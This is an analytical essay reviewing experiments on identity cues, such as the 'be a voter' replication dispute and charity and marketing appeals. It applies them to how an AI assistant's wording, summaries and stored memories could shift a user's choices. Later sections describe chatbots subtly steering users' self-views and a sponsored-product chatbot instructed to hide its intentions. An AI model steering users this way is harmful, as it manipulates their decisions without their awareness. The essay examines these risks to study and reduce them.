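Lodder and colleagues' meta-analysis of money priming is much less informative about identity. Money is not an identity, although it might remind a banker of their profession. The meta-analysis also counted an effect as positive if it went in the direction the experimenters predicted, whichever direction that was. An average of such effects can show that cues tend to do what researchers expect, but when an assistant asks Ana a question "as a parent", no experimenter has predicted which way her answer will move.

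## What happens when the identity is named aloud

In most priming experiments, the researchers hide the connection between the cue and the choice. But Ana can see the phrase "as someone who values health," and it also describes her, unlike a background question about family languages.

Because of these differences, results from subtle primes are a poor guide to what happens when an identity is named openly. Some primes may have failed because the cues were too faint, which isn't a problem with an open phrase. Others may have worked in part because participants didn't notice them, whereas someone who sees that a question is steering her can correct for it or push back. Experiments in which somebody openly told people what they were provide better evidence.

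### Tidy children and caring callers

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders (aged about ten) not to drop litter and to clean up after others. They repeatedly told one group that they were neat and tidy, and another that they should be. A control group heard neither message. The children told they were tidy improved considerably more than those told they should be.

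A second study tested the same idea with maths. Second graders who repeatedly heard that they were good at maths improved their scores more than the other children did, according to Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the study's data. The researchers tested the children again several weeks after the first tests.

Telling a child that he is tidy gives him a description he can accept and live up to, while telling him that he should be tidy implies that he isn't. The result is hard to explain as a reminder of an existing identity, because the researchers set out to teach tidiness and presumably began with many untidy children, who had no tidy identity to recall.

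The effect would probably be weaker for Ana. The children heard the message many times, from adults with authority over them, at an age when their self-image was still forming, while Ana would hear the phrase once. The finding also dates from 1975, long before researchers routinely registered their plans in advance, so it warrants the same skepticism as other striking results from that period.

The American Marketing Association's *Using identity to secure nonprofit donations* summarises a more recent experiment with adults, which Shang and colleagues ran during a nonprofit radio station's fundraiser. Women who phoned in gave 21% more on average when the person answering thanked them for being caring. The appeal worked differently for men. Shang and colleagues' explanation is that giving narrowed the gap between how moral the callers wanted to be and how moral they thought they were. But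 these women were already on the phone to a fundraiser, so the description fitted what they were doing. Telling a nurse that she values health while she is considering longer hours fits her situation less well.

### "Be a voter" or "vote"

*Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known test of naming an identity. People answered one of two versions of a ten-question survey about a coming election, which differed by only a few words. One version asked, for example, how important it was to them "to be a voter", and the other how important it was "to vote". "Voter" names a kind of person, so the researchers expected that wording to make people see voting as a way to become or remain that kind of person.

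In the first experiment, with 34 people, those who read the noun version were more interested in registering to vote, averaging 4.4 on a five-point scale compared with 3.4 for the other group. The other two experiments used official records of who voted, and in both the noun group voted at a higher rate. Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and their colleagues then ran three much larger tests.

| Election | People in the two groups | Turnout after "vote" | Turnout after "be a voter" |
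|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential, California | 88 | 81.8% | 95.5% |
| 2009 governor, New Jersey | 214 | 79.0% | 89.9% |
| 2014 primaries, three states | 4,468 | 31.1% | 30.1% |
| 2015 governors in three states, and Houston mayor | 3,078 | 44% | about 42% |
| 2016 presidential, seven states | 1,678 | 78.5% | 75.9% |

The original gains of 14 and 11 points are much larger than election campaigns usually achieve. A doorstep conversation raises turnout by about 7 points among those who answer the door, and a call from a volunteer raises it by about 3. The original estimates are also very uncertain. If the two groups were the same size in each experiment, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 27 points in California and from about 1 to 20 in New Jersey.

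Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, asked registered voters the original noun or verb questions by telephone in the four days before the 2014 primaries. Other voters heard an unrelated question about grocery shopping, or a short standard message saying that an election was coming and that many citizens would vote. Turnout was higher than in the grocery group by 0.9 points after the noun survey, 1.3 after the verb survey and 2.1 after the standard message. Only the standard message's effect was statistically significant, and that message used one question instead of ten.

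### The dispute over context and analysis

The original team objected that people value the label "voter" only when an election feels important. Nearly half of the 2014 primaries were uncontested, and fewer than 10% were competitive enough to get much public attention. The objection follows from the theory, because people who vote to claim an identity must want that identity, and few people are proud of voting in a race with one candidate.

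Gerber and colleagues answered that campaign messages usually work better in low-profile elections, because in high-profile ones people have already heard plenty of them. They also pointed out that the noun version's advantage was only 0.2 points among people who completed the survey the day before the vote, the timing closest to the original study. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because the pattern may not hold for messages that work by flattering people rather than informing them.

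The second test, in 2015, used contested elections and an internet survey, as the original study had. Gerber's team again reported no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed the data in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* and argued that the effect had replicated.

Their argument was partly about timing. The original surveys ended at nine in the morning on election day and excluded people who had already voted. The 2015 test ran from three days before the election until the polls closed and didn't exclude early voters. In Houston, 39% of all votes were cast before the study started, and no wording could have affected those voters. The rest of their argument was about statistics. Gerber's team had adjusted for 95 background variables, many of them closely related, and about 7% of the participants had an unduly large influence on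 the estimate.

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien ran all 270 analyses they considered reasonable. The median gain was 3.6 points, and half of the analyses were significant. They then shuffled the data 10,000 times, so that the wording could have no real effect, and only 1.5% of the shuffled sets produced a median gain as large. When they added 930 more analyses reflecting the choices Gerber's team had made, the median was still 2.9 points. The noun seemed to work one or two days before the election, with a median gain of 4.2 points, but not three days before.

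This shows that the 2015 data don't rule out a modest effect, but it is less convincing as a successful replication. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien used one-tailed tests, which count only a gain as evidence. They defend this choice because the original study predicted a gain, but this choice halves the p-value. Their simplest result, a gain of 5.8 points among people surveyed the day before, has a p-value of 0.036, which would be about 0.07 in an ordinary two-tailed test. They also found the two-day limit only after looking at the data. They acknowledge that they are not impartial, and the journal later corrected the paper, so its exact figures call for some caution.

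Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, ran a preregistered test with the survey on the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 2.6 points lower after the noun survey than after the verb survey. They claim that their one-sided interval excludes a large gain, but it has no upper limit, so it can't rule one out. With a standard error of 2 points, the ordinary two-sided interval runs from a loss of about 6.5 points to a gain of about 1.3, which excludes both the original estimates and the 4.2 points from the reanalysis.

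In the three states where the race was close, turnout was 0.8 points higher in the noun group, with an interval from about −5 to +6.5, so a gain of 4 points is still possible. Gerber, Huber and Fang also counted the roughly 19% of participants they couldn't find in the voting records as not having voted, which would shrink a real effect, but only by about a fifth.

The results from individual states help explain how the dispute began. In Ohio, among 223 people, turnout was 10.7 points higher in the 2016 noun group than in the verb group. The original New Jersey result was almost exactly the same, from a sample of almost the same size. In California, among 290 people, turnout was 9.8 points *lower* in the noun group. Both gaps shrank by more than half after adjusting for the participants' backgrounds. Samples this small can easily produce a 10-point difference in either direction by luck,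 and the original gains were probably mostly luck too.

The idea behind the noun wording, that nouns are the natural way to tie an action to the self, is also open to question. Weis, Nikadon and colleagues (2022), in *The verb–self link*, timed 168 people as they sorted words and found that people associated themselves more strongly with verbs than with nouns. This doesn't fit the idea, but it is weak evidence, because sorting words such as "deflect" is very different from deciding whether to vote.

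In the 2014 test, people who heard the noun version didn't vote more, but they gave more positive answers on seven of the ten survey questions and on the survey as a whole. Some of that gap may come from what the questions meant, since the two versions asked slightly different things. The survey result still matters more for Ana than turnout does, because wording that changes her answers would change her letter to the hospital even if it didn't affect her later behaviour.

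### Telling people what their identity requires

A phrase can name an identity and let people decide what follows from it, or it can also tell them what the identity requires. In *When Identity Marketing Backfires*, Bhattacharjee, Berger and Menon (2014) call these identity-referencing and identity-defining messages, respectively. Their examples include two real advertisements for DirecTV. "All the sports you love, all in one place" refers to sports fans, while "If you call yourself a sports fan, you gotta have DirecTV!" makes buying the service a condition of being one.

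They first asked 59 marketing executives to choose a slogan for an environmentally friendly soap. The largest group, 47.5%, chose "The only good choice for green consumers!", and 33.9% preferred "A good choice for green consumers". The executives expected the first slogan to sell the most soap.

The researchers then showed the soap to 243 members of the public. Some had just written about being a friend to the environment, and others about being a friend to their peers. In the first group, the average likelihood of buying, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.45 when the slogan mentioned neither the environment nor any identity, 4.36 when it called the soap a good choice for green consumers, and 2.74 when it called it the only good choice, which was the slogan the executives had favoured. Among people who had written about their peers, the slogans made no significant difference.

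Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that people use what they buy to express who they are, and that a purchase expresses little if somebody else has declared it compulsory. Green participants who read "the only good choice" also felt less able to express themselves freely through the soap. If people simply disliked bossy advertisements, the other participants should have disliked the slogan as well. Resistance was also greater among sports fans who said they hated restrictions on their freedom. Their interest in the television service averaged 3.90 after the mild message and 2.25 after the demanding one, while the difference among more easy-going fans was small and not significant.

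People who feel unsure of an identity can be an exception to this resistance. In another experiment, 162 parents wrote about times when they had felt either certain or uncertain, then answered questions about their children, which made them feel more or less sure of themselves as parents. They then saw an advertisement that called a sunscreen either "a great sunscreen" for parents or the only one for a "responsible parent". Parents who felt sure of themselves preferred the mild version, by 4.40 to 3.50, while those who felt unsure preferred the demanding one, by 4.44 to 3.73. Perhaps the unsure parents welcomed being told what a good parent does.

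All these results concern what people said they would buy, with roughly 40 to 50 people per condition, so the effects are probably overestimated, but the pattern is still useful. "As someone who values health, how many hours would you accept?" names an identity and leaves the number to Ana, so it resembles the mild slogan. "If you really valued your health, you wouldn't work more than 40 hours, would you?" resembles the demanding one. The second question might make her say 50 out of annoyance if she is confident about her health, or obediently say 40 if she is worried that she neglects it.

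### Identity in charity appeals

Kessler and Milkman (2018), *Identity in Charitable Giving*, tested open identity cues on a much larger scale and measured actual donations. The American Red Cross varied its fundraising letters to emphasise the recipient's identity as either a previous donor or a member of a local community. Both cues increased the share of people who gave. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, puts the samples at 17,061 people for the donor experiment and 41,104 for the community one in its summary, *Identity in Charitable Giving in the United States*.

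In the community experiment, 5.51% of people gave to a drive named for their city, compared with 4.12% for a state drive, 4.01% for an annual drive and 3.82% for a winter drive. The extra gifts were small, bringing the average gift to the city drive down to $44.79, against $53.04 for the others. If the other three drives were about the same size, the city drive raised roughly $2.47 a letter and the others $2.11, an improvement of about 17%. That is worth having for a charity, but naming the city changed whether someone gave for only about 15 people in every thousand.

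Kessler and Milkman also found that the donor cue worked better on people who gave regularly, and the community cue on people in smaller communities, where membership may mean more. This fits the idea that the cue brings out an identity people already have. But a city drive may also suggest that the money will stay in the city. If so, some of the extra donors may have given because of where the money would go, with little influence from their sense of belonging.

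Another field experiment gives this explanation some support. Henkel's *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* reports on an appeal to 105,000 donors that referred to their fellow donors. The charity meant the appeal to increase giving, but it cut giving by 33%, probably because mentioning a local group drew attention to needs close to home and away from the distant ones the money was for. Online experiments reproduced the result. *Giving from Cues*, another version of the paper, records that the researchers had preregistered the field experiment.

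Together, the two experiments show that openly mentioning a group can change real donations considerably, and that whether donations rise or fall depends on what else the mention brings to mind. Mentioning Ana's fellow nurses might likewise make her think of solidarity, the ward's staffing shortage or a colleague who burned out.

### Reminding, flattering, committing and presupposing

The phrase "as someone who values health" could affect Ana's answer by reminding her of something she cares about, complimenting her, committing her to a description that her answer then has to fit, or presupposing something false about her. These effects can occur together, but each should disappear under different conditions.

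A reminder works on an identity the person already has. Kessler and Milkman's donor experiment is the best evidence, because the letters went to people who had given before. The soap experiment is consistent with this, because the mild slogan helped only among people who had been thinking about the environment. The formula describes this effect, and a reminder should do nothing if she doesn't care about her health, if it is already on her mind, or if her health norm is close to what she would choose anyway.

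A compliment could influence even someone who had never thought of herself as careful about health, as it seems to have done with the untidy children, but it has to be one she wants. Bryan told National Geographic's *The power of nouns* that labels such as "energy saver" and "environmentalist" don't feel desirable enough to work. "Someone who values health" may be too weak a compliment, because nearly everybody values health and Ana has little reason to prove that she does. A compliment should also fail if she thinks the speaker is using it to get something from her.

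A person becomes committed to a description by not objecting to it. If Ana answers the question without objecting, she has in effect agreed that she values her health, and 60 hours would then sound inconsistent. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's stated beliefs cognitive dissonance, and have tried to use it to change behaviour, for instance to get people to save water on a university campus. The noun-wording experiments are also relevant, since a person who has just answered ten questions about being a voter has reason to act like one, but in the larger tests that reason made no measurable difference.

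People can often profess a value without having to act on it. Dickerson (1992), in *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation*, describes a study in which 94% of 500 people approved of picking up litter but only 2% picked up a piece the researcher had left for them. Taxpayers filing online in Guatemala had to choose between "I am an honest taxpayer who declares truthfully" and "I am a busy taxpayer who declares quickly", and *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* reports that this had no effect. *Walking the walk?*, a study of pledges to vote, calls the evidence that predicting one's own behaviour changes it "mixed". So a declaration should fail to commit people when it takes little effort, when time passes before the act, or when the description is vague enough to fit almost any act. Ana can value her health and still work 48 hours. But the description is more likely to affect her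 answer than her later conduct, because she answers seconds after it.

The phrase may also be false. Perhaps Ana cares no more about her health than anyone else does and was going to decide based on money. The question is about hours, so correcting the description takes an extra step, and she may not bother. We can learn little about this case from the experiments, because none of them compared true descriptions with false ones. Miller, Brickman and Bolen must have called some untidy children tidy, but they didn't give the children a chance to object.

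If Ana is sure the description is wrong, it may irritate her, or she may ignore it, as people tend to ignore feedback that contradicts how they see themselves. If she is unsure, she may accept it, as the uncertain parents accepted the demanding advertisement. Even if her number doesn't change, the false description can do harm, because anyone who reads "48 hours, as someone who values health" may conclude that she has weighed the effect on her health and is content with it.

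## How an AI assistant's question brings an identity forward

An assistant can bring one of Ana's identities to mind without using a phrase like "as someone who values health". It can describe her to herself, mention something she told it last month, or ask about her sleep before it asks about her work hours. It can also list evenings with her son as the advantage of one schedule and promotion as the advantage of another.

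No published experiment appears to have tested whether people choose differently when an assistant's question names one of their identities. Researchers have tested AI systems that fit their arguments to a person's job and values, chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and chatbots that interview people about what matters to them. Any prediction about Ana's hours is an inference from those studies and from the older experiments with questionnaires, letters and slogans.

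### A premise in the question

Suppose the assistant asks, "As someone who values health, how many hours a week would you accept?" and Ana replies, "45." She has answered the question about hours without confirming or disputing the description of her. In the formula, the phrase raised the weight of her health norm from 0.2 to 0.5, which lowered her answer from 48 to 45. The larger tests of the noun "voter" found that wording could change people's survey answers without changing whether they voted, so the phrase could plausibly change Ana's number, but the size of the change is a guess.

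A researcher gives everyone in a group the same premise, but an assistant's language model, the system that generates its text, writes a new question each time. If Ana mentions that she is tired, the model may call her "someone who values health", and if she mentions a training course, it may call her "someone who is ambitious". The assistant can name health as an identity without anyone having decided that it should, and the developer may not know how often it does so.

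The missing experiment would be easy to run. Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment on such judgements in which only the question differs between conditions. The researchers worded the questions to pull people's answers towards one or another mathematical model of preference. Two of the candidate questions were "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

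A similar experiment could ask some nurses how many hours they would accept and ask others the same question with the health premise added. If preferred hours have a standard deviation of 8, about 110 nurses in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-hour difference. Detecting a 1-hour difference would take about 1,000 in each group. A third group could receive a description that they had rejected in an earlier questionnaire, which would show the effect of a false premise.

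### A summary played back

In a long chat about the new post, Ana might complain about night shifts but not mention her career, because she takes her commitment to nursing for granted. At the end, the assistant might write, "It sounds as though your health and your evenings matter more to you than moving up. How many hours would you accept?" The assistant would be treating what she happened to talk about as a ranking of her identities.

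*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an early and influential chatbot that builds such summaries. The study recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests that someone might make to ChatGPT, such as a parent asking how to deal with a son who won't do his homework. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

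The chatbot usually began by asking what the person pays attention to when making choices of that kind. If they replied with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admire. It then wrote a "values card", with a title and a list of what the person pays attention to, which they could edit until satisfied. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes, 97% ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt well represented.

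This approval shows that people found the cards acceptable, but not that a different interview would have produced the same cards, since there was no second group that was asked different questions. Oyserman's explanation of why people feel stable suggests that the cards might have differed, because people have enough memories to support many descriptions of themselves. Ana might sincerely approve a card about dedication if the chatbot asked her about a colleague she admires, or a card about rest if it asked about her mother.

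One of the requests also named an identity. Everyone who picked that topic read a request that began "I am a Christian girl and am considering getting an abortion". A Christian participant may have answered more as a Christian than she would have if the request had mentioned only a girl. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can bias their method. The model also wrote the stories that participants used to judge whether one value was wiser than another.

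*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the cards from these interviews as a way to "reveal underlying criteria that guide decision-making". "Reveal" implies that people had these criteria before the interview. If cues also shape what people think an identity involves, the interview may have created some of the criteria.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, looked more closely at how people react to an AI system's account of them. Twenty people texted a chatbot called Day for a month, and a language model used the chats to estimate how much they cared about 19 values, such as achievement and tradition. The participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire on the same values. In an interview, they compared charts of the two sets of results without knowing which was which, and five thought the AI system's chart represented them better.

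About 64% of the system's scores were within one point of the person's own on a six-point scale. Two random scores would be that close about 44% of the time, so the portraits contained some information but also many errors. Some errors arose because the system assumed people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man had rated his concern for his country's security 5 out of 6, but the system gave him 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read its reasoning he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

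Yun and colleagues interpret his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. He might instead have realised that the questionnaire had prompted him to claim a concern he rarely has. Another participant had scored herself 5 for caring about nature, while the system had given her 2. She came to think the low score was fair because she does little to protect nature. The study had only twenty participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether such changes of mind came from insight or persuasion. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same study, concludes that the AI "actively mediated how participants understood their own values".

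If Ana tells the assistant about her bad nights but shares her enthusiasm for nursing only with colleagues, its summary will underrate how much her profession matters to her, as Day underrated the man's concern for security. Reading that summary just before she answers could lower the number she gives. This is an inference, because nobody in Yun and colleagues' study made a decision based on the charts.

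Some writers recommend summaries to support a user's own thinking. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) contrasts "We recommend X because you always choose X", which it says could make people dependent, with a message that someone's purchases suggest her priorities "are shifting toward sustainability". The second message invites reflection, but it is also the stronger identity cue because it describes the sort of person she is becoming.

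### A detail recalled from memory

The assistant might also ask, "Last month you said the long shifts were giving you migraines. How many hours would you accept now?" The detail is true, and Ana gave it herself. The question could still make her think of herself as someone who has to look after her health, even though it doesn't name an identity.

A reminder like this can also improve her decision, since migraines are a good reason to work less. It becomes a problem when the assistant leaves out something equally true and relevant that would push her the other way, for example if she also told it in the same week that running the ward for a fortnight was the best part of her year.

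*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude let users share their occupation, interests and values, and store memories to use in later answers. How an assistant uses this information depends partly on its instructions. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when language models should leave memories out, includes one set of instructions that tells the model to frame its responses with the user's stated beliefs and values "in ways that resonate with them". Another set tells the model to ignore all memories by default, and forbids it to refer to the user's beliefs or mention health information from memory. Ana would probably hear about her migraines under the first set, but she wouldn't under the second.

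*OP-Bench* (2026), which also tests models rather than people, found that assistants with memory generally bring in too much personal material, and that those with more sophisticated memory systems tend to do this more.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to a chatbot that has personal information about them. They had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations, which the researchers updated each night. Another group's chatbot received a portrait based on a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand. A control group's chatbot had no personal information.

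People noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to most of the outcomes. They did not feel closer to the chatbot than the control group did, accept more of its impossible suggestions, or regret more of what they had shared. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. However, on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no memories to draw on, only instructions to personalise, so the instructions probably put that group off, rather than any private detail.

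Willingness to take advice rose over the five days in every group. It rose fastest in the questionnaire group, which had closed about half of its initial gap by the last day. An exploratory analysis found that the memory group accepted slightly more of the chatbot's *plausible* suggestions in a final task (0.17 standard deviations). This is weak evidence because the researchers ran many exploratory tests without correcting for their number.

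The study doesn't rule out that recalled details affect choices like Ana's. None of its outcomes measured whether personal information moved people towards their work, family or health, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages, as Ana's and Carla's did.

### The order of the questions

Before asking Ana how many hours she would accept, the assistant could ask how she has been sleeping and then how much time she gets with her son. Or it could ask what she is proudest of at work and where she would like to be in five years. Each question is reasonable, and a thorough adviser might ask all of them.

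Asking Ana about her sleep before her working hours resembles the experiments that put a background questionnaire before a choice. Those experiments have replicated poorly, so there is little reason to expect a large effect from order alone. But their early questions had no obvious connection with the choice. Sleep is connected with working hours, so Ana doesn't need to think of herself as a health-conscious person for the first question to affect her answer. The effect could also go the other way. She might give a higher number than she would have otherwise because she assumes the assistant will take her bad sleep into account.

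An assistant can also base each question on the last answer. If Ana says that she has been sleeping badly, the next question will probably be about her health too, and by the time the assistant asks about hours, she may have talked about little besides her health. An experimenter's questionnaire is the same for everyone in the group, so the experiments can't show how much follow-up questions strengthen the effect of the first one.

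*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI agent meant to help people reflect on their plans, offers some evidence on how the subject of a question affects the reply. Participants said insightful things about themselves almost only on the first day, when the agent's script had them talk about their past. The later days were about planning. People may have had less to say by then anyway, but the finding fits the idea that people think about themselves differently when asked about their past than when asked about their next step.

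In the same trial, the participants the agent asked most often to make a decision ended up the most doubtful about their plans. The paper attributes this to the pressure to decide. But the agent asked again whenever someone hesitated, so people who already had doubts would have been asked more often. Even so, if an assistant repeats "So how many hours?" until Ana gives a number, she may not be firmly committed to it.

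### The considerations listed beside the options

Suppose the hospital offers three schedules, and the assistant adds a short note to each. It writes "home for supper most nights" beside 36 hours, "the usual pattern for senior nurses" beside 42 hours, and "the quickest route to running a ward" beside 48 hours. All the notes may be true. But 36 hours would also leave Ana time to study for a promotion, and 48 hours would pay for a better school. If the assistant noted those benefits instead, the short week would suit her as a professional and the long week would suit her as a parent.

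The closest experiment to this is a study of investment advice by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026). They showed data on three real drug companies, with the names removed, to 240 Americans with some investing experience and asked them to rank the companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, and ranked the companies again.

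The AI system argued for a ranking that the researchers assigned in rotation, regardless of the participant's own view. For half of the participants, it also had to connect every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, age, household or income, and to present their values as priorities. It might tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". All participants got the same underlying evidence, with the arguments in the same order. The researchers separately varied whether the system matched its tone to the participant's personality, and the matching had no reliable effect.

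With the personal details, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. The first group's final rankings were also closer to the AI system's. They rated the system no more trustworthy, intelligent or correct than the second group did, but they felt more influenced by it, averaging 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46.

Other results make the effect look smaller. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, and the personal details made no difference to how far these ratings moved towards the AI system's favourite. When three options are close, a slight change in preference can reverse their order, so the changes in ranking may reflect only that. The researchers collected the second ranking straight after a single conversation, while the transcript was still on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show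 whether anyone would have made the same choice a week later.

The experiment also doesn't show that identity caused the effect. Someone with a low income has good reason to care about losing money, so reminding her of her income may have made the argument more relevant. Or the reminder may have made her think about what a careful provider ought to do. Either could change the ranking in the same way. To tell them apart, researchers could compare a detail that bears on the decision, such as income, with one that evokes an identity but gives no extra reason to choose differently, such as where the person grew up.

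Other studies of tailored arguments have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which printed health materials worked better when tailored to the reader, but also experiments in which AI-written political messages worked no better when targeted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers gave AI models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some cases their age, education and party. Akbulut and colleagues describe this personalisation's effect as small compared with that of changing the model and its instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI systems' advantage over human persuaders to how much information they supply, and doesn't credit appeals to identity.

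Part of the explanation may be that a voter's job and age often matter little to whether a policy is good, though they matter a great deal to how many hours she should work. Ana's decision is more like the investors' than the voters', so tailored considerations are more likely to affect it.

### The memory loop

An assistant with memory can turn a momentary shift into a lasting record. Suppose it asks Ana how many hours she would accept as someone who values health. She says 45, but she would have said 48 if the assistant hadn't mentioned health. The assistant then stores "accepts up to 45 hours" without the wording of the question.

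Suppose the system also knows that her baseline preference is 50 hours and her health norm is 40, and takes 45 to be her ordinary answer. It would then calculate the weight of her health norm as

$$w = \frac{50-45}{50-40} = 0.5$$

when her ordinary weight is 0.2. Assistants don't do this calculation, but one that writes "puts her health before her work" in its notes has made the same mistake in words.

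The mistaken weight can do more damage than the mistaken number, because the assistant can apply it to other decisions. If the hospital asks Ana to cover for a colleague for a month, she might have a baseline of 60 hours for that month and the same health norm of 40. She would say 56 if asked, but an assistant that predicted her answer without asking would expect 50. The error would grow from 3 hours to 6.

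The note then affects the assistant's next question, which might be, "Since you've decided to put your health first, how many hours should I offer them?" This cue is stronger than the original phrase. If it raises the weight to 0.7, Ana says 43, and a system that stores 43 as her ordinary answer will infer a weight of 0.7. After two conversations, the recorded answer is 5 hours below what she would say if nobody mentioned health.

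*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) compares this kind of process with a social media feed, which adapts to what people click on and so influences what they click on next. The paper points out that a stored preference can shape later advice even if the underlying model learns nothing new from the conversation. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) warns of a similar loop in which a model increasingly reinforces a user's existing views, especially when the system has inferred the user's values and not just their preferred style.

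Memory systems can easily lose the question that produced an answer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used a memory-update prompt that instructs a language model to combine old and new information about a user's personality in at most 20 sentences. The prompt has no step for recording what led the user to reveal a trait.

Repeated answers can also look like confirmation. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 patterns in people's online activity and found that in 77% of them the person kept returning to the same kind of content. It describes such repetition as usually safe to treat as a long-term preference. That is reasonable when people return of their own accord, but if Ana says 45 twice because the assistant mentioned her health both times, her second answer adds little evidence to the first.

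So far only the record has drifted, and Ana would still say 48 if left alone. Suppose instead that each mention of health temporarily raises the weight by 0.3, and that a tenth of this increase remains afterward. After ten conversations the weight would ordinarily be 0.5, and she would say 45 without any prompting. The record would then be accurate, but only because the assistant had changed how she answers.

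It is unknown whether anything like a tenth would remain, and studies of chatbots and values disagree about how long shifts last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults gave advice on a series of dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their values after each one. For the second dilemma, some first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the others read a fixed AI-written response. The paper reports that the conversations shifted people's priorities towards themselves, but only temporarily. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report changes that persisted in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Dozens of conversations that return to the same identity may also affect people differently from a single conversation, since Oyserman's theory predicts that an identity comes to mind more easily if it has often come to mind before.

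Akbulut and colleagues' experiment put people in a loop of this kind for five days, with the chatbot's summaries feeding into the next day's conversation. They didn't measure whether participants came to resemble the summaries, but in another exploratory analysis they found that the amount of personal information people revealed grew faster in the memory group than in the control group. If that is right, the loop also gives the chatbot more personal information to summarize.

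### What would break the loop

The simplest remedy is to store the question with the answer, as in "45 hours, when the question mentioned health". If Ana later says 48 to a question that doesn't mention health, the assistant can see that the two answers may be compatible. Without the wording, it would look as if she had changed her mind.

*EgoVeil* (2026), a system that protects privacy in video from wearable cameras, similarly keeps separate records of a user's privacy preferences when they differ by context. When the user confirms or corrects a decision, the system compares it with the three most similar choices on record, and a language model labels it as repeated, conflicting, unrelated, or distinct because the context is different. An assistant could likewise treat the wording of a question as part of the context.

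The assistant should also not count an answer as evidence for a trait its question mentioned. Ana turning down overtime before anyone has brought up her health would be better evidence that she prioritises it. Occasionally asking without mentioning the stored identity would give her a chance to contradict the note. *PersonaMem-v3* argues that memory records should include how recent the evidence is, what counts against it, and when to stop using it. This matters because in 13% of the patterns it analysed, the person's interest faded over time.

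Showing Ana the note and asking her to correct it would catch obvious mistakes but would be less reliable for subtle ones. Because the note is itself a summary presented to her, she might accept it, as the man in Yun and colleagues' study accepted his low score. It would help to ask her what matters in this decision before showing her the note.

The strict instructions in *PersistBench* would go further and largely end the loop, since the assistant would never mention her beliefs or values from memory. But it would also never mention her migraines, which she may have told it about so that it would remember them. An assistant could instead remember facts, such as the date of the school concert and the hours she has agreed to, and leave out conclusions about what kind of person she is.

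### How an assistant differs from a survey or an advertisement

A pollster normally asks a question once and combines the answer with thousands of others. If the wording shifts everyone's answer by an hour, the published average is wrong, but nobody's contract changes. An assistant may ask Ana about her work every week, and it acts on her individual answer. Akbulut and colleagues found that people became more willing to take a chatbot's advice over five days, whether or not it knew anything about them, so people may resist a cue less in the tenth conversation than in the first.

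Advertisers also repeat their messages and know things about their audience, but the assistant may know what Ana said late at night about her health, her marriage and her manager. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out that one assistant may help the same person with work, relationships, shopping and emotional support. The assistant can therefore draw on something Ana confided in one of these conversations during another. An advertiser who knows that Ana is a parent can show her a picture of a child, while her assistant can mention the evening she cried because she had missed her son's concert.

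People also expect an advertisement to serve the advertiser, and can discount it. Ana has no such reason to be wary of a question that seems meant only to gather information. She is therefore probably less likely to object to the wording, but it may not influence her any more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22.4% of participants chose sponsored products from a search page that listed them first, and 26.8% did so when a chatbot listed them first without promoting them. When the chatbot promoted the products, 55.5% chose them, even though the researchers had warned participants and labelled the products as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions, 40.7% chose them.

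In that experiment, what the chatbot said mattered much more than the order of the products, and telling people its purpose did little to protect them from its influence. The hidden version may have persuaded fewer people because a chatbot can't push as hard while hiding its purpose. The chatbot was selling products, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about an assistant that asks a question and has nothing to sell.

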